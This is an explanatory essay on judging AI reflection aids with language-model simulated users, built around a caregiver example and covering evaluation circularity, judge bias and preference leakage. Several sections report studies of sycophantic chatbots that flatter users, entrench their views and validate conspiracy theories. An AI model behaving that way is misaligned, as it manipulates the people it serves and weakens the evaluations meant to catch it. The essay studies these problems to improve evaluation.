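# Using AI-Simulated Deliberators to Judge AI Reflection Aids: The Circularity Problem

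## Why reflection aids are hard to judge

A reflection aid is an AI system meant to help a person examine, clarify or revise their own values and preferences. It may be a purpose-built tool or an ordinary chatbot used to think through a decision. Developers can check a translation against the original text, but they have no comparable record of what a person would value after reflection. Some researchers therefore have another language model play the user, or a better-informed and more reflective version of the user, and treat its verdict as a score. A model in this role is called a simulated deliberator. This method may be circular, because if the simulated deliberator has the same biases as the aid and favors the same kinds of arguments and values, its approval may show little beyond that similarity.

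People use AI-simulated deliberators to judge reflection aids because simpler measures fail, as Ruth's case shows. She is fifty-two and earns a good salary managing projects for an engineering firm. Her father has Parkinson's disease and can no longer live alone. She can keep her job and pay for a carer, or resign and look after him herself. She initially means to keep the job, but after talking it through with an AI over three weeks, she decides to resign. A year later she says she would do the same again.

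A sound test of reflection aids has to distinguish between two possible explanations of these facts. In one, the AI asked Ruth what her father wanted and had her work out how long her savings would last, and she realized that she had been holding on to the salary out of habit. In the other, the AI echoed the guilt in her first message, in increasingly warm language, until staying at work felt like deserting him.

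### Satisfaction

The easiest way to judge a reflection aid is to ask Ruth how she liked it. But language models tend to agree with users, flatter them and affirm what they already think. Researchers call this sycophancy, and people tend to like it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much. They made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no extra instructions. An "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to disagree respectfully when appropriate. A "soft-sycophantic" version looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed only gently. A "hard-sycophantic" version put agreement ahead of accuracy. They randomly assigned 200 people to the versions and had them discuss three policy questions: content moderation on social media, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants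 recorded their opinion and their confidence before and after each discussion, and rated the AI for respect, satisfaction and trust on five-point scales.

Separately, the researchers tested each version on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A challenger argued for a wrong answer over several turns.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which the opinion changed | Discussions after which confidence fell |
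|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on neutral general-knowledge questions, so the instructions had changed how well the model resisted pressure but not what it knew. Participants liked the steadfast version least. After statistical adjustment, it scored 0.78 points below the baseline for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored 0.81 points below the hard-sycophantic version for respect and 0.52 for satisfaction, even though that version ended the pressure test with fewer than one answer in ten right.

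The confidence column matters for Ruth because a good aid might well leave her less sure, by helping her notice a question she had skipped. Participants lost confidence more often with the objective version than with the baseline (odds ratio 5.1), although the test across all four versions just missed significance after correction. If that pattern is real, judging aids by satisfaction penalizes those that make people less sure.

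Naveed and Fain acknowledge two limits of their study. Their prompts changed warmth and tone along with agreement, so participants may have disliked the manner of the disagreement more than the disagreement itself. The accuracy figures and the ratings also come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show anyone choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the first problem. The study compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, all with identical instructions on tone and conversational style. The neutral version laid out several perspectives without taking sides, which is roughly what one would want from a reflection aid. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters, such as career decisions, with one of the three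 versions or served as controls without an AI. Those who used the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were readier to act on the advice. Their intellectual humility was no different from the neutral group's (a gap of 0.01 standard deviations). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, unlabelled, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. The main reasons they gave were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

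Asking users a sharper question, such as whether the AI was fair, may not fix the measure. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic group became about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, reports that the sycophantic group also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, and that participants called the two models "objective" or "fair" about equally often. The researchers had told the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's conduct as unjustified, so a milder comparison might have produced smaller gaps. The more useful finding here is that users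 could not detect the sycophantic model's bias, which does not depend on how stern the other model was.

The picture is similar outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with the chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, hands their value judgements over to the AI or leads them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, with even the most common kind occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The data are observational, so they do not show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

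### Earlier wishes and later ones

Instead of asking Ruth how the conversations felt, an evaluator could compare the outcome with what she wanted. The difficulty is that she wanted different things at different times. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this choice into formal terms. They write $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, which takes in preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_\theta$ for the score that a person in that state would give to each step of what happens. Over $H$ steps the person moves from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_H$. An evaluator can add up the scores from the point of view of the start or of the end:

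$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI's action.

By the initial measure, an AI that helps Ruth hire an excellent carer and never mentions her father's wishes scores very well. An AI that shows her something new scores worse as soon as she acts on it. Carroll and colleagues call this danger lock-in. In their example, Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and a chatbot that serves his initial wishes will encourage them. Holding to the initial wishes can also go wrong in the opposite direction. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Ruth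 would be in Derek's position if she had begun by longing to care for her father and then found that she could not bear it.

The final measure is Ruth's own judgment a year later. This is appealing because people often see a decision more clearly afterwards. But by then the aid has changed the person who is judging, which is the changed-user problem. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Bob, whom an AI can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the later Bob does the scoring, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him, even when the AI has only one step in which to act.

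Sharma and colleagues found cases close to Bob's. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, then acted on them, for instance by ending relationships, and most of them kept believing the theories. In contrast, many users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners and relatives regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". One reading is that people can recognize in hindsight when an aid led them to act against values they still hold, but not when it altered the beliefs they would need in order to object. The evidence for this is thin because each group had only about fifty instances, and the method detects only regret that a user voices in the same conversation.

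Bob's case looks easy because most people already disapprove of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence look welcome. Ruth's two stories differ in this way. In both, she starts with one preference, talks to an AI, ends with the opposite preference and approves of the change. No formula that uses only her preferences before and after can distinguish the two stories.

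A cautious evaluator might accept only aids that every version of Ruth would prefer to no aid. Carroll and colleagues define such a rule, which they call unambiguous desirability, and find it safe but often useless. When a person's versions disagree sharply, as Bob's do, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

### What a better-informed self would want

Neither Ruth is especially well placed to judge. The earlier one had not worked out her finances or asked her father what he wanted, and the later one's view already reflects whatever effect the AI had on her. Philosophers have long proposed consulting an improved version of the person instead. On this view, a person's good is what she would want if she were informed and had reflected properly. Such theories are called ideal-advisor theories because the improved self advises the actual one.

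Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a person's desire irrational if it would fade once she repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton, in his essay "Moral Realism" (1986), extended this approach by asking what a fully informed and clear-thinking Ruth would want the *actual* Ruth to want, given that the actual Ruth has to live with the result. For example, the fully informed Ruth already knows everything about respite care and has no use for a leaflet on it, but she would want the actual Ruth to read one. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), applied the same idea to reasons for action. On his account, Ruth has reason to do what a fully rational Ruth would desire her to do in her actual circumstances, where full rationality includes having the relevant true beliefs and a coherent set of desires.

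Despite philosophers' objections, these theories give an evaluator a way, at least in principle, to tell Ruth's two stories apart, which the earlier measures do not. If her wish to resign rests on guilt that the AI stirred up, it should weaken once she sees clearly how that happened and what her father needs, but it should hold if it rests on what she learned about him and her savings. In practice, the ideal adviser does not exist, so an evaluator cannot consult her. Carroll and colleagues include a loosely related measure in their own list, which scores everything from a single privileged state $\theta^*$. They do not object to it provided that someone picks the right $\theta^*$, but they note that picking it is already a value judgement.

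### Reflective endorsement

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a standard that is closer to something measurable. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, as governing how people's preferences develop over time. Among other things, they require reflective endorsement, meaning that the person should approve, on later consideration, of how her preferences formed.

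The formal version starts from a trajectory $\tau$, which records the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the AI's actions and the way the system framed its options, at every step from 0 to $T$. The person's preferences at the end are $\theta_T$. Kanwal and Tran then define a cost,

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T),$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ is her dissatisfaction with the trajectory, judged from $\theta_T$. The cost is high if she would now prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if she stably endorses it. An AI's policy is admissible only if the cost stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$.

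Because the verdict covers the whole trajectory, Ruth can be glad that she is at home with her father and still object to the way the AI worked on her guilt. Asking only whether she is happy with her decision would miss that objection. But the judge is still Ruth at time $T$, so the changed-user problem remains. Kanwal and Tran also propose a separate cap on how far and how fast her preferences may move compared with a baseline in which the AI behaves differently or isn't involved. The cap would rule out some manipulation, but also some honest learning that is large and quick. Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor for an educational system; for Ruth it might be a talk with her sister.

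Kanwal and Tran leave open how to elicit $D_{\text{refl}}$, which parts of the trajectory to treat as revisable, and how to combine the different layers of what a person wants, from passing urges to lasting values. These questions are hard even when Ruth herself can be asked. As they point out in their review of the psychology, people often construct a preference at the moment someone asks for it, so the wording of the question partly determines the answer. Ruth may well give different replies to "Do you regret giving up your salary?" and "Are you glad of the time with your father?" on the same afternoon, and her reply may change again depending on whether she knows yet how things turned out. A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of an aid also cannot wait a year for each, or send Ruth back to make the decision twenty times.

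A simulated deliberator is one way to fill this gap. The developer gives a language model Ruth's circumstances and the record of her conversations, then asks it to answer as Ruth would after a year, or after learning all the relevant facts. The developer uses the dissatisfaction expressed in the answers as an estimate of Ruth's own. The model can produce these answers for every version of the aid in an afternoon.

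## How a language model is made to stand in for the reflective user

A language model asked to answer as Ruth could play several versions of her. It could play Ruth just after her three weeks of conversations with the AI, Ruth after a year of living with her decision, or a Ruth who has learned the relevant facts and argued the matter through. Developers build these simulated judges from different material, so a rating of eight out of ten means something different depending on which judge gives it.

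| Simulated judge | What the model receives | What the prompt asks | What developers take the score to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user as they are | A description of the user or a record of what they said, plus the aid's output | How good was this? | The rating the real user would give now |
| The user who knows the outcome | The same, plus an account of what the decision led to | How good was this, given what happened? | How well the aid served the user |
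| The user who has been informed or has deliberated | The same, plus facts, opposing arguments or a discussion with others | What do you think of it now? | The user's considered judgement |

The user as they are is the easiest of these to simulate, because the developer already has the conversation, but the prompt can still be worded in different ways. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) contains three prompts for having a model write a participant's reflection on a dialogue. One tells the model to analyse the dialogue from the participant's perspective, another tells it to simulate the participant, and the third tells it that it *is* the participant. A model told that it is Ruth has to speak for her instead of analysing her dialogue as an outside observer.

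Making this simulation more accurate does not solve the problem with satisfaction ratings. Real users preferred sycophantic AIs in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, so a faithful simulation of those users would prefer them too. If the simulated user penalizes flattery, the score may be more sensible, but it reflects the model's opinion and is a poor estimate of the user's.

To simulate a user who knows the outcome, the developer adds an account of what happened next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with a shopping chatbot, among other examples. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and picks a product, a model checks whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the evaluator learns the result before comparing two versions of the service. Such a result is easy to check when, for example, the customer wanted a television with a certain resolution. For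 Ruth, someone would have to write an account of the whole year, including how her father fared, and her verdict could depend on luck. If he died in the second month, she might regret resigning or be glad of it, and neither reaction would show whether the AI had helped her think.

The informed judge comes closest to the philosophers' ideal adviser. A developer might tell the model the cost of residential care, the usual course of Parkinson's disease, what Ruth's father wants and how the AI had played on her guilt, then ask the simulated Ruth whether she stands by her decision. To add deliberation, the developer could first have her debate the decision with other simulated people. If the developer tells the model only that Ruth has reflected for a year, without supplying facts or arguments, the model has to make up what she learned and how it affected her.

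### Simulated speakers from the House of Commons

A June 2026 bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology shows how a simulated user can score a reflection aid. In *How to design post-reflection dialogue from transcripts using the identified values*, Clatici (2026) asked whether a language model could read a debate transcript and write something to help one of the speakers reflect on the debate afterwards. The transcripts covered eight days of anonymized House of Commons debates from February 2026. Clatici did not have ethics approval to collect ratings from people, so language models played the speakers and rated the results.

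The generating model received a transcript and definitions of four values: safety, privacy, autonomy and societal well-being. It was prompted to address one speaker, Person X, and explore whether the debate had respected those values, covering every value tension and point of contention that involved Person X. The judging model received the same transcript and definitions, along with the finished reflection. It was prompted to consider the reflection from Person X's perspective and rate from 1 to 10 how effectively it had explored each of the four values and the points of contention, giving five scores in all.

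This judge represents the user as they are. The model is given only what was said in the chamber and isn't prompted to imagine any later events or further thought. Clatici built the personas from transcripts because this is cheap and easy to reproduce, because it might capture the speakers' state of mind at the time, and because real people may answer untruthfully. But politicians in the Commons also speak for their party, their constituents and the official record, so a model given only a transcript will simulate the public speaker. A reflection aid may be most useful for thoughts that the speaker kept out of the speech.

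Clatici used three small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. All three ran on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. No model rated its own work, which left six pairings of generator and judge. Each pairing went through the eight transcripts ten times with different random seeds, for a total of 480 single-turn runs. In each run, the judge rated one finished reflection.

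In another 480 runs, the model playing Person X replied to the reflection and the generator responded, for up to four turns each. The conversation ended early if the persona said it was satisfied. The same persona then gave the marks.

| Generator | Judge | Mean mark, single-turn | Mean mark, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Gemma 4 | 7.67 | 8.04 |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen 3 | 8.18 | 6.84 |
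| Gemma 4 | Llama 3.2 | 7.05 | 8.07 |
| Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 | 7.65 | 8.64 |
| Qwen 3 | Llama 3.2 | 5.75 | 7.83 |
| Qwen 3 | Gemma 4 | 7.35 | 8.71 |
| All pairings | | 7.27 | 8.02 |

Privacy had the lowest average in both formats (5.89 and 7.05), and societal well-being had the highest (7.86 and 8.65). Clatici concluded that the method can produce reflections that the personas rate favourably, and that the personas rate conversations more favourably on average.

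The first conclusion depends on a pass mark of 50%, or 5 out of 10, which Clatici chose as a sign of a net positive effect. Only one average for an individual value fell below it, the 4.14 for privacy when Llama scored Qwen's single reflections. But the pass mark was low, since the midpoint of a 1-to-10 scale is 5.5. The same pairing also scored below that midpoint on autonomy (5.14) and societal well-being (5.49).

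A higher bar would not have helped much, though, because the experiment has no baseline for interpreting a score of 7. Clatici did not include a negative control, meaning a deliberately useless or manipulative aid that a sound judge should score low. One option would have been to give each persona a reflection on a different debate. If those had also averaged about 7, the personas could hardly have been responding to the quality of the reflection. If they had averaged 3, the 7.27 would be some evidence of quality.

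The judging prompt only requires the persona to rate how effectively the text explored four values, and a competent summary could score well on that without making anyone think. The persona doesn't have to say whether it noticed something new, changed its mind or approves of how the aid influenced it. The marks are therefore further from reflective endorsement, as Kanwal and Tran define it, than the word "reflection" suggests.

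The comparison between single reflections and conversations has a different weakness, because the persona in the conversations helped write the text that it later scored. It could also end the exchange by declaring itself satisfied. If it was not satisfied, the generator could try again, up to the limit of four turns. Clatici does not report how many conversations ended early, so the average gain of 0.75 points could come from better reflection, greater length or the stopping rule. Clatici names length as a possible cause and does not claim that conversation is inherently better.

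The marks also depended on which model did the judging. Qwen's single reflections averaged 5.75 when Llama judged them and 7.35 when Gemma did. The format could also change which generator a developer would choose based on the marks. Both judges that marked Llama's single reflections scored them higher than the rival generator's, but both scored its conversations lower.

Clatici rightly keeps the generator and the judge separate. The stated aim was to stop one model's training and style from shaping both the reflection and its marks. But with only three models, any two generators had just one judge in common, so the results can't show whether judges agree on which generator is better.

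The generator and the judge were separate models, but both read the same transcript and used the same four definitions. If a speaker opposed a bill for a private reason that did not appear in the transcript, the generator would miss it and the judge would have no evidence of the omission. The same would happen with Ruth if both models had only conversations in which she never mentioned that she disliked her job. Using models from different companies would not supply the missing information.

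Clatici presents the work as a proof of concept and describes the marks as model-based approximations of human responses, which is fair for a student project with small models. The project shows that such a test can be run with few resources, but it offers no evidence about whether a politician would find the reflections useful.

### Separating the user from the judge

In Clatici's design, one model both plays the user and does the scoring. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, separate these jobs. An "advisee" plays a person looking for help, an "advisor" responds, and an "auditor" scores the conversation. The advisee is a user simulator, a language model that talks and reacts as a given user would, but its approval does not decide the score. Each advisee played someone who had just learned that a close relative had dementia,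 a situation similar to Ruth's. The advisors were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2.

Before using simulated people to test anything, Fonseca and colleagues checked whether they behaved like the people described in their prompts. They wrote five psychological profiles and added a variant of two of them, changing only the gender in one and only the age in the other, which gave seven advisees. Each profile specified ten characteristics, including personality traits, ways of coping, resilience and reactance (the tendency to resist being told what to do). Each of the four models played all seven advisees, producing 28 conversations. The models then played the advisees again without the psychological profiles but with the same demographic details, scenario and task.

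Auditor models that had not received the profiles read the conversations and estimated each characteristic from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the estimates of four auditors and compared them with the profiles. Including a profile in the prompt changed how the simulated people talked. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.78 with a profile, depending on which model played the advisee, and between 0.29 and 0.41 without one. It was above zero even without a profile because the auditors could infer something about the characteristics from the scenario and demographic details.

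The effect looks smaller on another measure. The researchers divided the scale into low, medium and high bands and counted how often the auditors' estimate fell in the right one. When GPT-4.1 played the advisees, the estimate was in the right band for 63% of the characteristics if the model had been given a profile and 53% if it hadn't. For the other models, a profile raised the share by between 7 and 12 percentage points. A developer who specifies that a simulated Ruth is stubborn or unsure of herself should not assume that the trait will be recognizable.

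Individual auditors were also less reliable than the panel. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, a single auditor scored 0.71 and the average of four scored 0.91. Agreement was weakest on reactance, at 0.49 for a single auditor. This is a problem for testing reflection aids, because a person who resents advice may need a very different conversation from one who welcomes it.

This check goes further than anything in Clatici's thesis, but it doesn't involve people. The same four language models wrote the advisees' words and, as auditors, interpreted them. The auditors' success shows that such models can recognize a profile in the text. A real caregiver with little confidence in her ability to cope might write quite differently, or react differently to the same advice.

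In the later studies, GPT-4.1 played all the advisees, and GPT-5.4, the only auditor, rated how far the advisor had calmed the person, supported her basic psychological needs and followed good practice in crisis support. The four advisors were indistinguishable on emotional stabilization. All four wrote too much, talked more than they listened and started solving problems before they had explored the situation. These faults would also make a reflection aid poor, although Fonseca and colleagues were testing crisis support, not help with values.

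Measures such as the ratio of talking to listening are easier to check than a score out of ten, because anyone can count the words again. But they still depend on the simulator. If the simulated caregiver writes shorter messages than real caregivers do, almost any advisor will look talkative.

Taking the verdict away from the simulated user also changes what the score measures. An auditor with a list of good practices can detect when an AI lectures or rushes Ruth, but it can't determine from the list whether giving up her job fits what she cares about, which a simulated deliberator is supposed to judge.

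### Predicting a judgement instead of acting it out

A developer could also have a model predict a person's ratings instead of role-playing the person. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reviews two systems that do this to find statements a group can support. In the Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, participants write their opinions and a language model drafts several group statements. Each participant has already ranked some statements on an unrelated issue, and a model trained on those rankings predicts how much that person will like each draft. The participants then rank the four most promising drafts themselves, comment on the winner and repeat the process.

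The other system, Generative Social Choice, gives a language model a person's survey answers and some of their past ratings, then asks it to predict how that person would rate a new statement. Revel and Pénigaud report that the system's developers compared these predictions with real users' ratings and found a significant association.

Both systems predict a rating that the person could give today, so researchers can check the prediction by asking. A considered judgement does not exist until the person has reflected. To train a model to predict Ruth's considered judgement, a developer would need examples of people like her before and after they had thought a decision through. A simulated judge was attractive because those data were lacking.

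Revel and Pénigaud propose an "AI Reflector", in which a language model asks real people to examine their own opinions and offers them arguments, personal testimony and contrary facts where these help. The model then summarizes what many people have written. Revel and Pénigaud do not propose to predict considered judgements, and they say they do not intend the tool to simulate how citizens at large would deliberate.

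They have a theoretical reason for caution. They think the will of the public is indeterminate, meaning that what people want depends on the procedure used to find out. Part of their argument concerns voting, where different ways of counting the same ballots can produce different winners, and that part does not apply neatly to one person. But they also argue, like Kanwal and Tran, that the way someone elicits a preference helps shape it. Ruth might reach one conclusion after a weekend with her sister and another after a month in a support group for carers. If so, a model trained to predict the result of either process would be accurate only about that process.

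A defender of prediction could reply that a person would reach some conclusions through any reasonable way of reflecting. If Ruth would decide to resign after the weekend, after the month and after an evening alone with her accounts, it hardly matters which of these reflections the model predicts. This reply is strongest in easy cases, and people may turn to reflection aids mostly for hard ones.

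*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* comes closer to proposing a prediction, but of outcomes. In this position paper, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. They suggest three kinds of training signal. The cheapest scores individual replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. A more expensive one is a model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from part of it. The most expensive compares whole conversations by whether people later report less regret or more clarity.

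A predictor of this kind would learn from people who had used the AI and answered questions days or weeks later. Its scores would therefore be based on human reports, and it would not need to pretend to be Ruth. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to decide which outcome counts. Regret is the obvious candidate, but it brings back the changed-user problem, because people who were thoroughly persuaded by a conversation may never feel regret. The proposal includes no experiment, so how often this would happen is unknown.

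In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a related tool in bioethics, the "personalized patient preference predictor", for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. It would be a language model adapted to a patient's own writing, and it would estimate which treatment she would choose given the values she already holds. To judge a reflection aid, the model would also have to estimate what a user would choose after thinking harder.

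### The missing informed judge

Informing real participants and letting them deliberate before asking their opinion is an established method. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of the public answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, and answers the survey again. Researchers treat the second answers as an estimate of what the wider public would think if it had also studied and discussed the issue.

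Researchers have used language models to simulate such exercises. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), for example, compares simulated participants with the panel of a real deliberative poll from 2017. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the simulated members of a citizens' assembly each receive a profile based on census data and vote between two outcomes. The share of votes for each outcome then becomes a target for changing another model's preferences. In both papers, the simulated people give opinions on policies or outcomes, not on an AI that helped someone reflect.

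Researchers have tested some of these designs and only described others. Clatici tested a simulation of the user as they are, on reflections, without human ratings. Liang and colleagues tested a simulation of the user who knows the outcome, on advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. Fonseca and colleagues tested a simulated user with a separate auditor, in crisis support. AI Reflectors and the outcome predictor for well-being are still proposals. A brief search of preprints found no test of a simulated user who is informed or has deliberated and who scores a reflection aid, though a search that small could easily miss one.

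Such a test would not be hard to set up. A researcher could take Clatici's reflections, brief half of the personas with relevant facts that are missing from the transcripts, and compare the two halves' marks. In a more demanding version, suggested by Ruth's case, the researcher would write two conversations that both end with her decision to resign. In one, the AI would help her discover what her father wants, and in the other it would play on her guilt. To pass, the informed judge would have to give the second conversation a lower mark.

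## What makes the test circular, and when that does damage

Suppose a researcher runs the test with Ruth's two conversations, and the informed judge gives both nine out of ten. The conversations may have been equally good. Or the models behind the aid and the judge may both tend to treat guilt as a sign of love, in which case the judge misses the fault that this tendency produced.

This is evaluative circularity, the state of a test whose judge depends on the same dispositions as the thing it judges. A disposition here means any stable tendency of a model, such as what it leaves out, which arguments it favors or what it assumes a good daughter would do. The argument for distrusting the score runs as follows:

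1. A simulated deliberator scores the aid.
2. The score depends on the judging model's dispositions.
3. The aid influences people through the same dispositions, or similar ones.
4. Where those dispositions are mistaken, aid and judge make the same mistake.
5. So approval does not separate a good aid from one with those faults.

The argument applies only to errors that the aid and the judge share, so it doesn't show that the score is meaningless. An aid that quotes the wrong price for residential care can still fail if the judge has the right price.

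### Does each step hold?

In a fully automated test, a simulated deliberator does the scoring by design. The Habermas Machine avoids this because people do the final ranking. Fonseca and colleagues left the verdict to a separate auditor, but this does not avoid the problem if the auditor is also a language model.

The score depends more on the judge's dispositions for some questions than for others. Competent models should agree on whether a television has the resolution a customer wanted. Ruth's case leaves far more for the model to fill in, as did Clatici's debates, where the marks depended on which model judged them.

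The claim that aid and judge have similar dispositions is easier to dispute, because writing a reply and assessing one are different tasks. People can write a manipulative letter in anger and recognize it as manipulative the next morning, and a model told to look for emotional pressure may flag a sentence it wrote itself. The tasks overlap more in search engines, the subject of *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), because ranking documents and judging the ranking both require a model to estimate how relevant a document is to a query. A reflection aid asks, listens and responds, while its judge reads the finished conversation. But both tasks depend on the model's judgment of what would be a good reason to give up a career, and in Ruth's case a shared error about that would matter most.

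Even when two models share a disposition, it may be a sound one. Two accountants who learned from the same textbook will agree on most sums because the textbook is right. Agreement is therefore hard to interpret. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that models may agree because they reasoned independently, because they both saw the test questions in training, or because they inherited a common way of deciding from related training. The paper proposes looking at the structure of the models' errors instead, but that works only for questions with known answers, and Ruth's question doesn't have one.

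### Noise, bias and optimization

Random noise is the easiest problem to tell apart from circularity. A model may score the same conversation six on one run and eight on the next, and averaging many runs removes most of this variation. A shared error remains after averaging because it affects every run in the same direction.

Averaging also fails to remove ordinary biases in the judge, but these may be unrelated to the aid. For example, some models favor whichever of two answers comes first, and a developer can correct for that by showing the answers in both orders. Other judges favor long answers, including those from a human counsellor. This bias becomes circular when the aid comes from a model that also tends to write long answers.

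Optimizing against a flawed score is also a different problem from circularity. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start using it as a target. If a company trains an aid on Ruth's thumbs-up, the aid may learn to flatter her, even though she is not a language model and need not share its dispositions. Circularity can distort the first score, before anyone has used it to change the aid.

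*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions in its list of thirteen ways language-model judges can mislead researchers who build search systems. It uses "circularity" more narrowly, for cases where the judge's signal leaks into the system under test. It lists self-preference (a model's tendency to score its own or closely related output higher than its quality warrants) and Goodhart's law as separate items.

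An example with invented numbers shows why a larger study does not help. Suppose a simulated judge scores aids by this rule:

$$\text{score}=\text{true benefit}+0.8\times\text{articulateness}$$

Aid A asks short, plain questions. Its true benefit is 0.2 and its articulateness is 0, so it scores 0.2. Aid B writes beautifully but leaves people slightly worse off. Its true benefit is −0.1 and its articulateness is 0.5, so it scores 0.3 and ranks above Aid A.

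Adding more simulated users would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking, because A's true benefit is 0.3 higher than B's but simulated scores favor B. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a study with 100 simulated users per aid would typically put B ahead by about 0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.24. The developer might reasonably wait before choosing. With 10,000 users per aid, the interval would shrink to between 0.09 and 0.11.

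The damage also depends on which aids the developer compares. If A were as articulate as B, it would score 0.6 against B's 0.3, and the same biased judge would rank them correctly. B scores higher only when it leads A in articulateness by more than 0.375, which is the 0.3 difference in benefit divided by 0.8. Two versions of one chatbot may be similar enough in style for the judge to rank them correctly. Comparing a chatbot with a printed list of questions is riskier, because the chatbot is likely to have much more of the articulateness that the judge overrates.

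Replacing the judge would help if the new judge weighted articulateness below 0.6. A judge with a weight of 0.75 would repeat the mistake, and closely related judges are more likely to have similar weights.

### How closely aid and judge are related

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how a judge model's relatedness to the models it judges affects its judgments. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The large models then judged these "students", their own and each other's, against one another on two standard sets of questions.

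To measure favoritism, the researchers compared how two judges rated the same student. Let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $AVG(i,j)$ be the mean of $WR(i,i)$ and $WR(i,j)$. The preference leakage score is

$$PLS(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i)-AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)}+\frac{WR(j,j)-AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right).$$

If each judge gave its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge's student 40%, the score would be 20%. The actual results, averaged over the two sets of questions, were:

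| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score in the bottom row compares the judges only with each other, so a value close to zero could mean that neither favors its own student or that both overrate the same kinds of answers. This score therefore cannot rule out shared error, which is the kind that matters for reflection aids.

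Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage averaged 23.6% when the two were the same model, and 19.3% when one descended from the other and the training instructions were the same. It was 8.9% for models from the same series and 2.8% for models from the same family but a different series. These figures come from a single pair of students, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. Leakage also grew with the proportion of training answers that came from the related model, and it was worst on subjective questions, the kind a reflection aid handles.

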